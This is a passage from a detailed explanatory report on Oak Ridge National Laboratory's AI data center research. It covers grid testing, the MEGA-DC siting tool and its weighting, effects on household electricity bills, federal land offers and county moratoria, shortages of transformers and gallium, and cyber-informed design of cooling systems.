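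The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has larger equipment than Oak Ridge and has already used it for data centers. Slides from NLR (2026) show a test in which a 7-megawatt grid simulator imitated a data center's fluctuating load while connected to a real gas generator and a 1-megawatt battery, which absorbed the fluctuations. NLR also tested a controller from Verrus, a data center company, on a simulated 70-megawatt site. Oak Ridge has Frontier and Lux, and it would contribute most by combining measurements from those machines with tests at GRID-C.

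Chinthavali's slides, from four months before the institute launched, suggest that such coordination was needed. The slides outline research on the data center as a "grid asset", with targets of 30% lower losses and 20% lower costs. A slide on grid data analysis lists "too many projects siloed" as a problem and describes Oak Ridge as behind industry. That slide covers only one field, but it is better evidence of the need for an institute than anything in the launch release.

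### Whether results from Frontier apply to commercial sites

Physical results should carry over best, because water cooling and rectifiers work the same way regardless of what a computer runs or who owns it. Power models can also work on commercial AI computers. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* reports that the software in the Phoenix trial predicted its cluster's power use with a typical error of 4.52%. That is similar to ExaDigiT's errors, although the two groups measured error differently and the Phoenix cluster was very small.

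Results about jobs are harder to apply. In the 183-day replay, Frontier finished about 1,575 jobs a day. The average job ran for 39 minutes on 268 nodes, less than 3% of the machine, so about 35 jobs of that size would fill it. If the power use of 35 equal jobs rises and falls independently, the swings partly cancel. Relative to its size, the total then swings about a sixth (1/√35) as much as a single job does. A company training a large model may use a whole building for one job that runs for weeks, with no other jobs to offset its swings. Frontier's benchmark runs are a better guide to that kind of training than its ordinary work, but neither is much like the AI services that Lux will run.

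AI training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), or roughly 10 to 340 times Frontier's 29-megawatt peak. Engineers can scale up cooling by building more loops. But a campus of several gigawatts can affect the voltage and frequency of the surrounding grid in ways that Frontier can't.

Ownership also limits what Oak Ridge can learn about commercial data centers. The laboratory runs the computer, the cooling plant and the network that distributes power around its campus, so it can change all three together. At a commercial site, a landlord may own the building, a tenant the servers and a utility the power lines, while the tenant's customers decide when jobs run. Using a control system that works at Oak Ridge at such a site might require four companies to agree on who pays when the system delays a job.

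More data from companies would help with all of this, but companies rarely share measurements of their load. Chinthavali's slides list "lack of data" first among the challenges for data center research. Oak Ridge could set an example by publishing the job and power records from Frontier that it used to test ExaDigiT, with users' names removed. Researchers in Italy, Japan and France have already published similar records.

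### The workshop's two requests

The February workshop called for validated load models and a "resilience hub". Grid planners use load models to predict how a data center will respond when the voltage or frequency changes. Validating a model means comparing its predictions with recordings from a data center during real faults.

Planners have more models than they did a year ago, but few have been validated. A month before the workshop, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had already built a library of models, which it describes in *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (2026). These models are generic, so a planner still has to find the right settings for a particular site. The November simulation of a 100-megawatt data center adds detail, but its developers tested it with simulated disturbances. Such tests show that a model works as its designers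 intended, but a real UPS may behave differently. The fault recorders that NERC asked grid companies to install in May could provide the measurements needed to validate the models, if data center owners let researchers use them.

As of early December 2026, Oak Ridge does not seem to have released a validated load model of a commercial data center or opened a resilience hub. The load model is the more realistic near-term goal for the institute, because GRID-C could base models on its own tests of common UPS units without waiting for data center companies to share their records.

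## Choosing sites and sharing costs

Oak Ridge's planning tool, MEGA-DC, helps states compare counties as places for data centers. The ranking depends on how much weight a state chooses to give spare grid capacity, water, jobs and household bills. A data center lowers its neighbors' electricity bills if it pays more than it costs to serve. Bills rise if it pays less, or if the utility builds for a data center that never arrives. Near the laboratory, two counties have moved to pause data center development for two years, and the Department of Energy has turned down the proposals it requested for its own land.

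### What MEGA-DC measures

The Department of Energy funds MEGA-DC, short for Modeling the Energy Growth Associated with Data Centers. Iyer and Supriya Chinthavali (who is not the director of GRID-C) described it in *Modeling Energy Growth Associated with Data Center (MEGA-DC)* (2025), eight months before the institute launched. The team belongs to the laboratory's national security directorate, while Wagner runs the energy directorate. The institute could help the two directorates work together.

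| What a state may care about | How MEGA-DC judges it |
|---|---|
| Grid capacity | Spare capacity at substations; models of transmission lines and power reserves |
| Water | Access to water and limits on its supply |
| Resilience | More than ten years of power outage records; resilience models for over 3,100 counties |
| Economic benefit | A model of how spending on a data center spreads through the economy |
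| Affordability | What households pay for electricity, gas, water and rent, compared with their income |

The tool also factors in land, natural hazards, worker availability, fiber-optic lines, fuel for backup generators, regulation and public opinion, according to Carvalhaes (2025) in *NASEO Powering Up Data Centers Webinar*. Much of the data is public. T&D World's *Data Centers and Utilities*, an article by Oak Ridge researchers, lists federal energy statistics, the accounts utilities file with FERC, and the Census Bureau's survey of household incomes.

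The tool is not public. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *MEGA-DC ™ Terms of Use*, dated 1 September 2026, limit it to federal staff, their contractors and state agencies that the laboratory has approved. The researchers' article also mentions regulated utilities as users, but the terms do not. Neither document mentions county or city governments, which usually control zoning. The laboratory's login page, *Data Center Affordability & Feasibility with MEGA-DC*, still labels the tool a beta version and has a placeholder where an explanation of the model's assumptions could go.

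The researchers say they have deployed MEGA-DC in ten states, but they don't name the states, so outsiders can't check whether it led any of them to choose a different site or write a different rule.

Other groups have made more of their work public. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) offers a downloadable public map of existing data centers and projected sites for new ones. Vabson, Za’ter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers in the United States*, published the code for a model that looks for the cheapest of 3,066 counties in which to build a 200-megawatt data center. Their model counts construction, electricity, fiber and water, with a penalty for using scarce water, but not the effect on other customers' bills. MEGA-DC's affordability model is its most distinctive part, so letting others inspect it would be especially useful.

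### Two invented counties

Carvalhaes's slides describe two steps for turning all this data into a list of good locations. One is Pareto optimization, which discards any county that another county beats on everything. The other is scalarization, which combines a county's separate scores into one number:

total score = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w₅·s₅

Each s is a score from 0 to 100, and each w is the weight, or share of the total, that the user gives to that criterion. The laboratory has not published its exact formulas, but a simple version shows how the method works. Suppose a state is comparing two invented counties, Ashby and Birch. Ashby has a strong grid but little water, and many of its households already struggle with their bills. Birch has a weak grid but plenty of water, and few of its households struggle with their bills.

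| | Ashby | Birch | Weight if the state wants to build quickly | Weight if the state worries about households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid capacity | 90 | 50 | 40% | 20% |
| Water | 40 | 80 | 10% | 20% |
| Resilience | 70 | 60 | 20% | 10% |
| Economic benefit | 80 | 60 | 20% | 10% |
| Affordability | 30 | 80 | 10% | 40% |

With the weights for building quickly:

- Ashby: 36 + 4 + 14 + 16 + 3 = 73
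- Birch: 20 + 8 + 12 + 12 + 8 = 60

With the weights for protecting households:

- Ashby: 18 + 8 + 7 + 8 + 12 = 53
- Birch: 10 + 16 + 6 + 6 + 32 = 70

The ranking reverses even though neither county has changed. More data would not settle the matter, because the two sets of weights reflect different views about what a data center should do for a state. Two officials who disagree about Ashby can at least find out whether they disagree about the facts or the weights, but someone with the authority to choose still has to make the decision. The terms of use are consistent with this, stating that the system "does not recommend or endorse any policy decisions".

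The tool can still rule out bad options. If a third county scored 45, 70, 50, 50 and 70, Birch would score higher on every criterion, so no set of weights could put the third county first.

Some value choices are less visible than the weights. Suppose 500 megawatts of spare grid capacity earns a score of 100. If the designers decide that 1,000 megawatts should earn 100 instead, both counties' grid scores fall by half, and Ashby's lead under the first set of weights shrinks from 13 points to 5. Adding scores together also lets a high grid score make up for a low water score. A state that finds this unacceptable would have to set a minimum water score, which is also a value choice. If an agency uses MEGA-DC to defend a decision, it should publish the weights, scales and any minimums along with the ranking, because residents can't log in to see them.

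### What it has found so far

The affordability model starts from energy burden, the share of a household's income that goes on energy. The researchers count a burden above 6% as high. ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026), a report from a Tennessee think tank, puts the average household bill in the parts of the state with data centers at $149.10 a month. For a family with an income of $30,000, the burden from electricity alone is:

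$149.10 × 12 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 5.96%

A 3% increase in the bill would raise this family's energy spending to 6.14% of its income, above the threshold. A family with an income of $100,000 and the same bill would go from spending 1.79% of its income to 1.84% and would hardly notice.

MEGA-DC weighs this "pain" against the "gain" of higher incomes from new business, but the two may fall on different people. If well-paid engineers move to a county, its median income rises and electricity looks more affordable on average, even though the family with $30,000 is worse off. The model also works at the neighborhood level, which should reveal some of these differences.

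The researchers analyzed more than ten years of data and found that electricity has generally become more affordable since 2010, especially in cities, and that affordability in rural counties began to improve around 2020. They warn that rising rates could cancel the recent gains in household income. These findings describe household budgets in general and don't isolate the effect of data centers.

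The researchers' economic results are more specific, but harder to believe. They estimate that a hypothetical $1 billion data center would create 3,000 to 5,000 jobs, add $450 million to $800 million in economic product and generate over $100 million a year in taxes. They calculated that the same investment in Culpeper County, Virginia, would produce $1.33 billion of economic output in the county and $1.66 billion across the state. About a fifth of the statewide output would therefore occur outside the county that hosts the data center.

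The model assumes that 68% of a $1 billion investment is spent on computing equipment. Hardly any of that $680 million would stay in a rural county, because the chips and servers come from elsewhere. But the model's estimate of $1.33 billion in local output suggests that it counts most of the equipment spending as local activity.

Loudoun County, also in Virginia, offers a rough check on the tax figure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* puts the county's tax revenue from data centers at more than $875 million in one year. One area of Loudoun has up to 4,248 megawatts of data centers. If they cost only $10 million per megawatt to build and equip, they cost $42 billion in total, and the county collects about $21 million a year for each $1 billion. The Oak Ridge estimate of $100 million is about five times as high. It may include state and federal taxes, or taxes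 paid only during construction, but a county that budgeted for that amount every year would probably collect less.

The job figure also needs care, because models like this one usually count a year of work as a job and include work at suppliers. For a far larger project in Ohio, the department expects 10,000 construction jobs and just over 2,000 permanent ones. The researchers call their method preliminary and are building a better model, in which prices and wages can respond to the new demand.

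### How a data center changes other customers' bills

Most of a utility's costs are for lines, power plants and borrowed money, and these stay nearly the same however much electricity it sells. The rest, mainly fuel, rise with each megawatt-hour sold. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 million megawatt-hours, and spends $40 per megawatt-hour on fuel and purchased power. Its fixed costs come to $100 per megawatt-hour, so its customers pay an average of $140.

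Once connected, the 100-megawatt example data center draws 120 megawatts with overhead, or 1,051,200 megawatt-hours a year. As a large customer, it pays only $80 per megawatt-hour. Of that, $40 covers fuel and the other $40 contributes about $42 million a year toward fixed costs. Other customers' bills depend on how much new equipment the utility has to buy. The last column uses the Tennessee average of 13.8 megawatt-hours per household, from ThinkTennessee.

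| What happens | Other customers pay, per megawatt-hour | Change for a household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The grid has room, so the utility needs no new equipment | $135.80 | −$58 |
| New equipment costs $30 million a year | $138.80 | −$17 |
| New equipment costs $80 million a year | $143.80 | +$52 |
| The utility spends the $80 million a year, but the data center never opens | $148.00 | +$110 |

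The data center contributes $42 million, so it helps its neighbors as long as the new equipment costs less than that. It can do so even if it pays a much lower rate than they do, so a low rate doesn't prove that households are subsidizing it.

Data centers can also raise bills through the wholesale market, where many utilities buy electricity. The most expensive power plant needed at any hour sets the market price, so when new demand brings costlier plants into use, everyone pays more. In the example, an increase of $4 per megawatt-hour would cancel the $58 saving. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, a November 2026 paper partly by researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, concludes that this effect is larger than the cost of reinforcing the grid. If that is right, making data centers pay for their own lines and substations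 would not prevent the larger part of the increase in bills.

### The evidence on bills

The best evidence in defense of data centers is about the past. The Oak Ridge researchers cite a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, which found that recent rate increases came mainly from replacing and maintaining old equipment rather than from data centers. Growth in sales can help pay for that work. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). Without them, Oregon's utilities would have had almost no new sales to spread their fixed costs over. Whether Oregon's households gained depends on what the utilities had to build to serve the data centers.

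ThinkTennessee, however, reports that electricity bills rose 1.6% between 2023 and 2024 in the parts of Tennessee that host data centers, compared with 1.3% for the whole state. Within the host areas, household bills rose 3.2% while commercial bills, which include data centers', fell 0.2%. This is weak evidence that data centers caused the increase. It covers one year, and a bill can rise because of a cold winter as well as a higher rate. Tennessee's data centers also cluster around Memphis, Nashville and Knoxville, which may differ from the rest of the state in many other ways. The most useful comparison would be between household bills in areas with and without data centers.

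Past bills are also a poor guide to future ones, because the growth is so recent. Data centers in the region served by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) used 9.2 million megawatt-hours in 2025, about seven times as much as five years earlier. In July 2025 the TVA had requests from data centers for another 11,000 megawatts. ThinkTennessee estimates that data centers running, under construction or planned in Tennessee total about 2,200 megawatts. Nobody expects all the data centers behind the TVA requests to be built. But if the TVA builds too few power plants, it may have to buy expensive power from others, and if it builds too many, its existing customers will pay for plants they don't need.

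### Contracts that protect households

Regulators can move much of this risk to the data center. Ohio, Washington and Indiana have experimented with measures such as minimum purchases, which make a large customer pay for a set amount of electricity whether or not it uses it, according to T&D World's *Turning Data Centers Into Grid Assets* (2025), another article by Oak Ridge staff. Suppose the example data center signs for at least 80% of its expected use and then never opens. It still owes:

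0.8 × 1,051,200 × $80 ≈ $67 million a year

The utility burns no fuel for it, so all of this goes toward the $80 million of unneeded equipment. Each household's loss falls from $110 a year to about $18.

A commitment to buy a minimum amount of power protects a utility only if the company that signs it can pay. A developer may set up a separate company with few assets for each site and let it go bankrupt. Utilities can ask for a deposit or a guarantee from a richer parent company, and charge a fee for leaving early. They also need long contracts, because a power plant can run for decades and a ten-year commitment may cover only part of its cost.

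The federal government's contribution is President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to the Department of Energy, it requires technology companies to bring or buy new power supplies to meet their needs, pay for all the new delivery equipment they require and negotiate separate rates. These terms are sensible, and new supply could limit the effect on wholesale prices. But the pledge does little to protect households until a regulator or utility writes its terms into an enforceable contract.

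Data centers can also generate their own power "behind the meter", on their side of the connection to the utility. The MEGA-DC team says about 30% of new projects are considering behind-the-meter generation or storage, and in its 2026 article the team is enthusiastic about the potential to "shift costs away from residential customers". A year earlier, Iyer and Chinthavali warned that backup-only and off-grid data centers "shift upgrade costs to ratepayers".

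Both can be true, depending on whether the site keeps a grid connection. If a site with its own power plant never uses the grid, the utility doesn't need to build anything for it. If the site keeps a full connection as a backup and buys only 5% of its electricity from the utility, it contributes about $2 million a year in the example instead of $42 million, but the lines must still be able to carry all 120 megawatts. Charging sites for the capacity they reserve as well as the energy they use would fix this. The tone also changes between the two documents, a reminder that people who build a neutral planning tool can favor particular solutions.

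### The offer of land at Oak Ridge

In 2025 the Department of Energy began looking for sites on its own land where private companies could build AI data centers. Its early request for information listed 16 candidates. Microgrid Knowledge's *DOE* (2025) reported that by July the department had chosen Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio, was one of the 16 but was not chosen.

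The department requested proposals for two tracts at Oak Ridge on 27 October 2025, with a deadline of 1 December. The 95-acre tract lies just west of the laboratory. The 150-acre tract is at the East Tennessee Technology Park, and 83 of its acres belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, where the K-25 plant once enriched uranium for atomic bombs.

Proposals arrived, according to Pounds, so the department had them when the institute launched in February. In its launch release, the laboratory wrote that the department had chosen the reservation for big AI data centers and power plants. This was accurate, but the department had only chosen where to invite developers and had not selected one.

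The department had turned the proposals down by August 2026. Ben Williams, a spokesman for its Oak Ridge cleanup office, gave only one reason, that the department wanted to focus on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He also said the department "has not yet decided on future missions for Oak Ridge" or whether they would include large data centers.

Size may have been part of the reason. Two separate tracts totaling 245 acres, a third of that inside a historical park, would have been poorly suited to a project on the scale of those planned at Portsmouth and Paducah. At Portsmouth, the department is working with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 gigawatts of new power generation. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI will be the tenant for an initial 4.25 gigawatts of data center capacity and that NVIDIA may extend the deal to another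 3.75. At Paducah, a developer plans a $100 billion campus, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 29 July 2026). *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as a data center and gas complex.

The Portsmouth deal also includes the kind of guarantee that utilities want. NVIDIA is backing part of OpenAI's lease and power commitments, covering about 4 gigawatts over 20 years, because young AI companies may have plenty of customers but lack the credit to sign for so much infrastructure. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030. It reduces the risk to Ohio's other electricity customers, but would protect them least in a slump that hurt both NVIDIA and OpenAI.

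### The county moratoria

The city of Oak Ridge lies in Anderson and Roane counties, which have both moved to pause new data centers for two years. Roane's commissioners voted on 13 July 2026 to ask the regional planning commission for the pause, according to WIVK's *Roane County Commission Seeks Two-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026). Pounds reported in August that both pauses were going into effect.

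Several small Tennessee counties had passed temporary bans on data centers by mid-June, and Nashville's council had approved one almost unanimously in the first of its votes, according to Morales (2026) in *Multiple small Tennessee counties pass temporary data center bans*. Local governments said they needed time to study how to manage such large projects. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group based in Knoxville, wants an 18-month halt to new large data centers in Tennessee, Georgia, Florida and the Carolinas to allow time for rules on transparency, pollution, cost and risk, according to Smith in *4 Reasons the Southeast Should Pause the Data Center Gold Rush*.

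Opponents around Oak Ridge object mainly to data centers' use of electricity and water, and to their effects on the environment, utilities and local customers. Supporters point to investment and tax revenue. The Department of Energy argues that the country must build quickly to stay ahead in AI, and that communities benefit when it does. It credits data centers with supporting 74,000 jobs in Virginia, and says revenue linked to one in Louisiana helped pay Richland Parish teachers bonuses of more than $50,000.

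Both sides have a point, and which argument fits a county depends on local details. A county with spare grid capacity, a modest population and a large new taxpayer could do very well, while one with a strained grid and a generous tax break for the developer could end up with higher bills and little benefit. Two years is long enough for the counties to find out which case applies to them, if they use the time for that. MEGA-DC should help, but although its developers work a few miles away, its terms of use seem to require Anderson and Roane to go through a state agency.

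The moratoria probably did not cause the department's retreat. They don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning, and counties generally can't impose zoning on the federal government's own projects. The department's larger deals were also elsewhere. Still, local hostility probably made Oak Ridge less attractive, and a private developer on federal land would need its neighbors' cooperation for roads, water and workers. None of this affects Lux and Discovery, which are the laboratory's own computers.

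### Nuclear plans since August

The U.S. Department of Energy seems to have made no new offer of Oak Ridge land for data centers as of early December 2026. It has been promoting the area for nuclear power instead. The department's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026), published three weeks before Pounds's report, calls Oak Ridge an "American Energy Hub" and names companies planning to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel and build small reactors there. It reports that the department has already transferred more than 2,500 acres to the community and that planned investment totals about $10 billion.

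On 2 December the department put Tennessee on a shortlist of three states for a "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus" near Oak Ridge, according to Focal News' *Tennessee Lawmakers, Local Officials Push Back on Federal Nuclear Waste Plan*. State legislators and local officials oppose the part of the plan that would bring in spent nuclear fuel. Governor-elect Marsha Blackburn has presented the nuclear expansion as a way to supply technology companies with electricity for computing, so Oak Ridge may generate power for data centers that other places agree to host.

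## Supply chains and security

Builders of US data centers wait two to five years for large transformers and gas turbines. Oak Ridge's materials scientists can do little to shorten those waits, which depend on how many factories companies build and how soon. They can do more about the supply of gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, although the Chinese government can change that supply much faster than research can. For security, the institute has adopted a sound design method from Idaho National Laboratory, and Oak Ridge has long experience with quantum communication. As of early December 2026, the institute itself does not seem to have published results on supply chains or security.

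### Equipment on order

Participants in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's February workshop said gas turbines, switchgear, transformers and circuit boards were scarce. The laboratory's agenda lists panelists from the cable maker Southwire, the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the metals company Indium Corporation and S&P Global. The panel included no one from the utilities and data center builders that are waiting for this equipment.

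Much of the available data on transformer lead times comes from one consulting firm, Wood Mackenzie. Even the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, used the firm's averages of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024 in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that the average for large units had reached 128 weeks by the second quarter of 2025. *Power Transformer Lead Times Hit Record Highs* (Garrett, 2026) gives the same figure for June 2026, so the record it reports may be a year old.

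The table also uses PwC analysts' estimate for the largest transformers, reported by pv magazine USA (2026), and the switchgear figure from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

| Equipment | What it does | Reported wait |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | Lowers the voltage for a large site or a substation | 128 weeks on average, up to four years for the largest |
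| Generator step-up transformer | Raises a power plant's voltage for long-distance lines | 144 weeks on average |
| Distribution transformer | Lowers the voltage again near the customer | 30 weeks on average |
| Switchgear | Isolates faults and switches between supplies | Some suppliers have sold their output through 2028 |
| Gas turbine | Drives a generator | Three to five years |

Gas turbine makers give conflicting estimates of delivery times, sometimes within one company. A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). Its chief executive put the wait at about three years, according to EUCI. S&P Global reported in June that the company had a backlog of about 60 gigawatts and expected to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts this year. At that rate, the backlog would take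 almost four years to clear. Mitsubishi Power's order books are full through 2030, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

GE Vernova expected to have at least 110 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations by the end of 2026, but it had 116 by July, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Some of those reservations may never become orders, because a developer that asks several utilities to power one data center has the same reason to hold a place in more than one turbine queue.

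A data center can't open until its last essential part arrives. The computers in the 100-megawatt example cost about $68,000 an hour whether they run or not, so if they are installed before the transformer arrives, each week of waiting costs more than $11 million. This helps explain why buyers keep ordering transformers even though, by Garrett's figures, prices have risen 77% since 2019.

Imports fill much of the gap. Wood Mackenzie estimated that foreign factories would supply 80% of large high-voltage transformers in the year of its study, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. Manufacturers have also announced nearly $1.8 billion of new factories in North America, POWER Magazine reports. Eaton is spending $340 million on a plant in South Carolina that should open by 2027. Even so, Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers,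 the ground-level metal cabinets that supply large buildings, including data centers, to get worse. Data centers may therefore wait longer than the 30-week average for distribution transformers.

Circuit boards take less time to make than any of this equipment, but nearly all of it contains them, so a shortage can delay a pump drive or a protective relay as easily as a server.

### The materials behind the equipment

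| Material | Use in a data center or its power supply | US supply |
|---|---|---|
| Grain-oriented electrical steel | Transformer cores | One domestic producer, Cleveland-Cliffs |
| Copper | Cables, busways, transformer coils, cold plates | Domestic mines, plus imports |
| Natural graphite | Lithium-ion batteries | All imported, nearly half from China |
| Indium | Solder; soft layers that carry heat from chip to cold plate | All imported |
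| Gallium | Fast-switching power converters | All imported |

The crystals in electrical steel line up in one direction, so the grid's alternating current can magnetize a transformer core back and forth while wasting far less energy as heat than it would in ordinary steel. According to Garrett, Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer, so a new American transformer factory has to buy from that company or import the steel. The import figures for graphite and indium are from the US Geological Survey (USGS), as reported in *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. China is a major source of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports, according to USGS (2026).

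A list of supplier countries can be misleading, as gallium shows. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, the raw metal that refiners start from, but it supplied only 18% of US gallium metal imports in 2021–24. Canada supplied 28%, Japan 22% and Germany 16%, according to *Gallium*, the USGS's annual summary (Schnebele, 2026). Germany stopped producing primary gallium in 2016, and Japan makes about 3,000 kilograms a year. Much of what Canada, Japan and Germany sell to the US must therefore be Chinese metal that they have refined, or metal they have recovered from factory scrap.

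China banned gallium exports to the US in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. US gallium imports still more than doubled in 2025, to about 25,000 kilograms, while the average price rose by about 30% to $580 a kilogram. The ban covered most of that year, so the metal probably came through other countries. Reported US consumption was only 19,000 kilograms and consumers' reported stocks barely changed, which suggests that someone other than these consumers was stockpiling.

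China's suspension of some export controls on dual-use items was due to end on 27 November 2026. Three days earlier, China extended it by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The suspended rules also include stricter checks on graphite exports. A separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A company that makes power converters can't plan a product around a two-month extension, so it has to hold stock, find another source or design products that don't use gallium.

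### Why a small metal market is hard to enter

Nobody digs a mine for gallium. Refiners recover it as a by-product of aluminum and zinc ores, in which it is very thinly spread. Bauxite, the main aluminum ore, contains about 50 grams per metric ton. To supply the 19,000 kilograms that the US uses each year, refiners would have to process at least:

19,000 kilograms ÷ 0.05 kilograms per ton = 380,000 tons of bauxite

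In practice they would need more, since no process captures all the gallium. A large aluminum industry could handle that quantity, and some American zinc ores contain about as much gallium as bauxite does.

The harder problem is that few private investors would build an American plant. At $580 a kilogram, annual US consumption is worth about $11 million. Chinese plants could also produce 700,000 kilograms a year more than they do now, about 37 times what the US uses, so Chinese producers could undercut a new American one at any time.

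The federal government is therefore paying for early work on domestic gallium production. In September 2025, the Department of Energy offered up to $6 million for research on recovering gallium from aluminum and zinc processing. Two months later, the Department of War awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. That award is almost three times the value of the gallium the country uses in a year. If either project succeeds, the US will produce primary gallium for the first time since 1987, but the producer may need a guaranteed buyer to stay in business.

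Schnebele reports that one facility in New York recovers substantial amounts of gallium from chip-manufacturing waste, but that nobody in the US recovers it from worn-out products. Each device contains very little gallium, in a thin layer bonded to other materials. Copper and transformer steel are much easier to recycle, because an old transformer contains tons of both in large pieces.

### Remedies that need other scarce parts

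Designers can also use less of a scarce material, as the move to 800 volts does with copper.

Solid-state transformers look like a way around the transformer queue. They need far less iron and copper, and their small high-frequency cores use other magnetic materials than grid transformer steel. But they need a lot of semiconductors. A design for a 13,200-volt line with eight modules on each of three phases has 24 modules. If each module has four switches to convert the incoming current and eight for the high-frequency stage, the count is:

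24 × (4 + 8) = 288 switches

At 34,500 volts, the same design needs about 19 modules per phase and 684 switches, while an ordinary transformer has none. Every module also needs capacitors, sensors, cooling and a control circuit board. The workshop listed circuit boards as scarce too.

An 800-volt building with an ordinary transformer still needs semiconductors in its rectifier. But a rapid move to solid-state transformers would replace some of the demand for electrical steel with demand for high-voltage chips, mostly silicon carbide, which carmakers also want. Gallium nitride converters like Oak Ridge's have a similar supply problem, though companies could build converters with silicon if gallium ran short, and those converters would perform worse.

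New factories and new designs need trained people. Workers still do much of the winding and insulating of large transformers by hand, and an electrician's apprenticeship in the US usually takes four or five years, longer than the wait for most transformers. Technicians who know alternating current and air conditioning will also have to learn 800-volt direct current and liquid cooling, where mistakes are more dangerous or more expensive. Oak Ridge could let trainees practice on its cooling rigs and the equipment at GRID-C, though this would reach only dozens of the thousands of people the industry needs.

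### What materials scientists can change

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the institute will identify and develop materials that improve cooling, power electronics and reliability. Its researchers could look for magnetic materials that stay efficient at high frequency, solders that need less indium, or a cheaper way to extract gallium from waste. The Genesis Mission's critical minerals challenge may fund such work.

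Oak Ridge may be able to help sooner by testing substitute materials than by inventing new ones. A utility that expects its equipment to last 40 years will be reluctant to buy a transformer core or battery made with a substitute material unless there is evidence that it will last. If Oak Ridge ran samples for months at high temperatures and under heavy loads, and published how they aged, buyers would have more suppliers to choose from.

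None of this will help a developer who needs a turbine in 2028. Manufacturers decide whether to add production lines, and they are wary of doing so because demand fell after earlier booms. Governments decide on tariffs, export bans and purchase guarantees. New materials usually take years to move from the laboratory to a factory, so Oak Ridge should focus on the shortages of the 2030s.

Shortages also make security worse, because a buyer facing a three-year queue has a strong reason to accept equipment from an unfamiliar supplier and less time to inspect it. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that intense demand has created a "concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain" for AI hardware. Malicious changes made at the factory could survive even if the owner reinstalls all the software.

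### Cooling that stays safe when its controls fail

In cyber-informed engineering, engineers assume that an intruder may get past ordinary cybersecurity defenses, and they design machinery so that the intruder still can't cause severe physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory leads this work for the Department of Energy. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 principles as questions, including "How do I turn 'what ifs' into 'even ifs'?"

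In a cooling plant, for example, sensors measure the water's temperature and pressure, a small computer compares the readings with target values, and pumps and valves carry out the computer's commands. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) points out that an attacker could falsify the readings, alter the computer's program or change its commands. The engineer therefore starts by identifying the damage to prevent, such as a burst pipe or an overheated rack, and adds a safeguard that doesn't rely on the readings, the program or the commands.

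For a burst pipe, the safeguard can be a relief valve. A spring holds a disc closed against the water, and the valve opens when:

pressure × area of the disc > force of the spring

With a disc of 1 square inch and a spring force of 80 pounds, the valve opens at 80 pounds per square inch. If the pipes can withstand 100, they are safe however the computer runs the pumps. The valve has no software or network connection, so a remote intruder can't change its setting. But it depends on sound pipes, and the flawed weld at Oak Ridge failed at about 50 pounds per square inch, too low a pressure to open this valve.

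Overheating needs a different safeguard. Suppose the water stops moving in a 100-kilowatt rack that contains 50 kilograms of it. If the heat spreads evenly, the water warms by:

100 ÷ (50 × 4.19) ≈ 0.5°C per second

A temperature rise of 30°C in about a minute is too fast for a technician to respond to. A simple thermostat on the rack, wired directly to the rack's power switch, could turn off the servers without going through the control computer.

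If an attack stopped every pump and a thousand thermostats then tripped together, the grid would lose more than 100 megawatts of demand in seconds. Engineers could limit this by dividing the cooling plant into loops with separate controls, so that one compromised computer affects only a few racks. Frontier already has separate coolant distribution units, but they give little protection if one computer controls them all.

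Other safeguards are cheaper. Lampe and Gold suggest pump drives whose settings can be changed only with physical switches on the device. An intruder would then have to go to the pump in person, but so would the operator, which is inconvenient at a site with hundreds of pumps. They also suggest using three sensors and acting on a reading only when two of them support it. This works best if the three sensors don't share a network or a manufacturer.

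Mechanical safeguards usually prevent one specific kind of damage, so engineers have to design them case by case. A relief valve, for example, would not stop the theft of an AI model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents cyber-informed engineering as an addition to normal cybersecurity.

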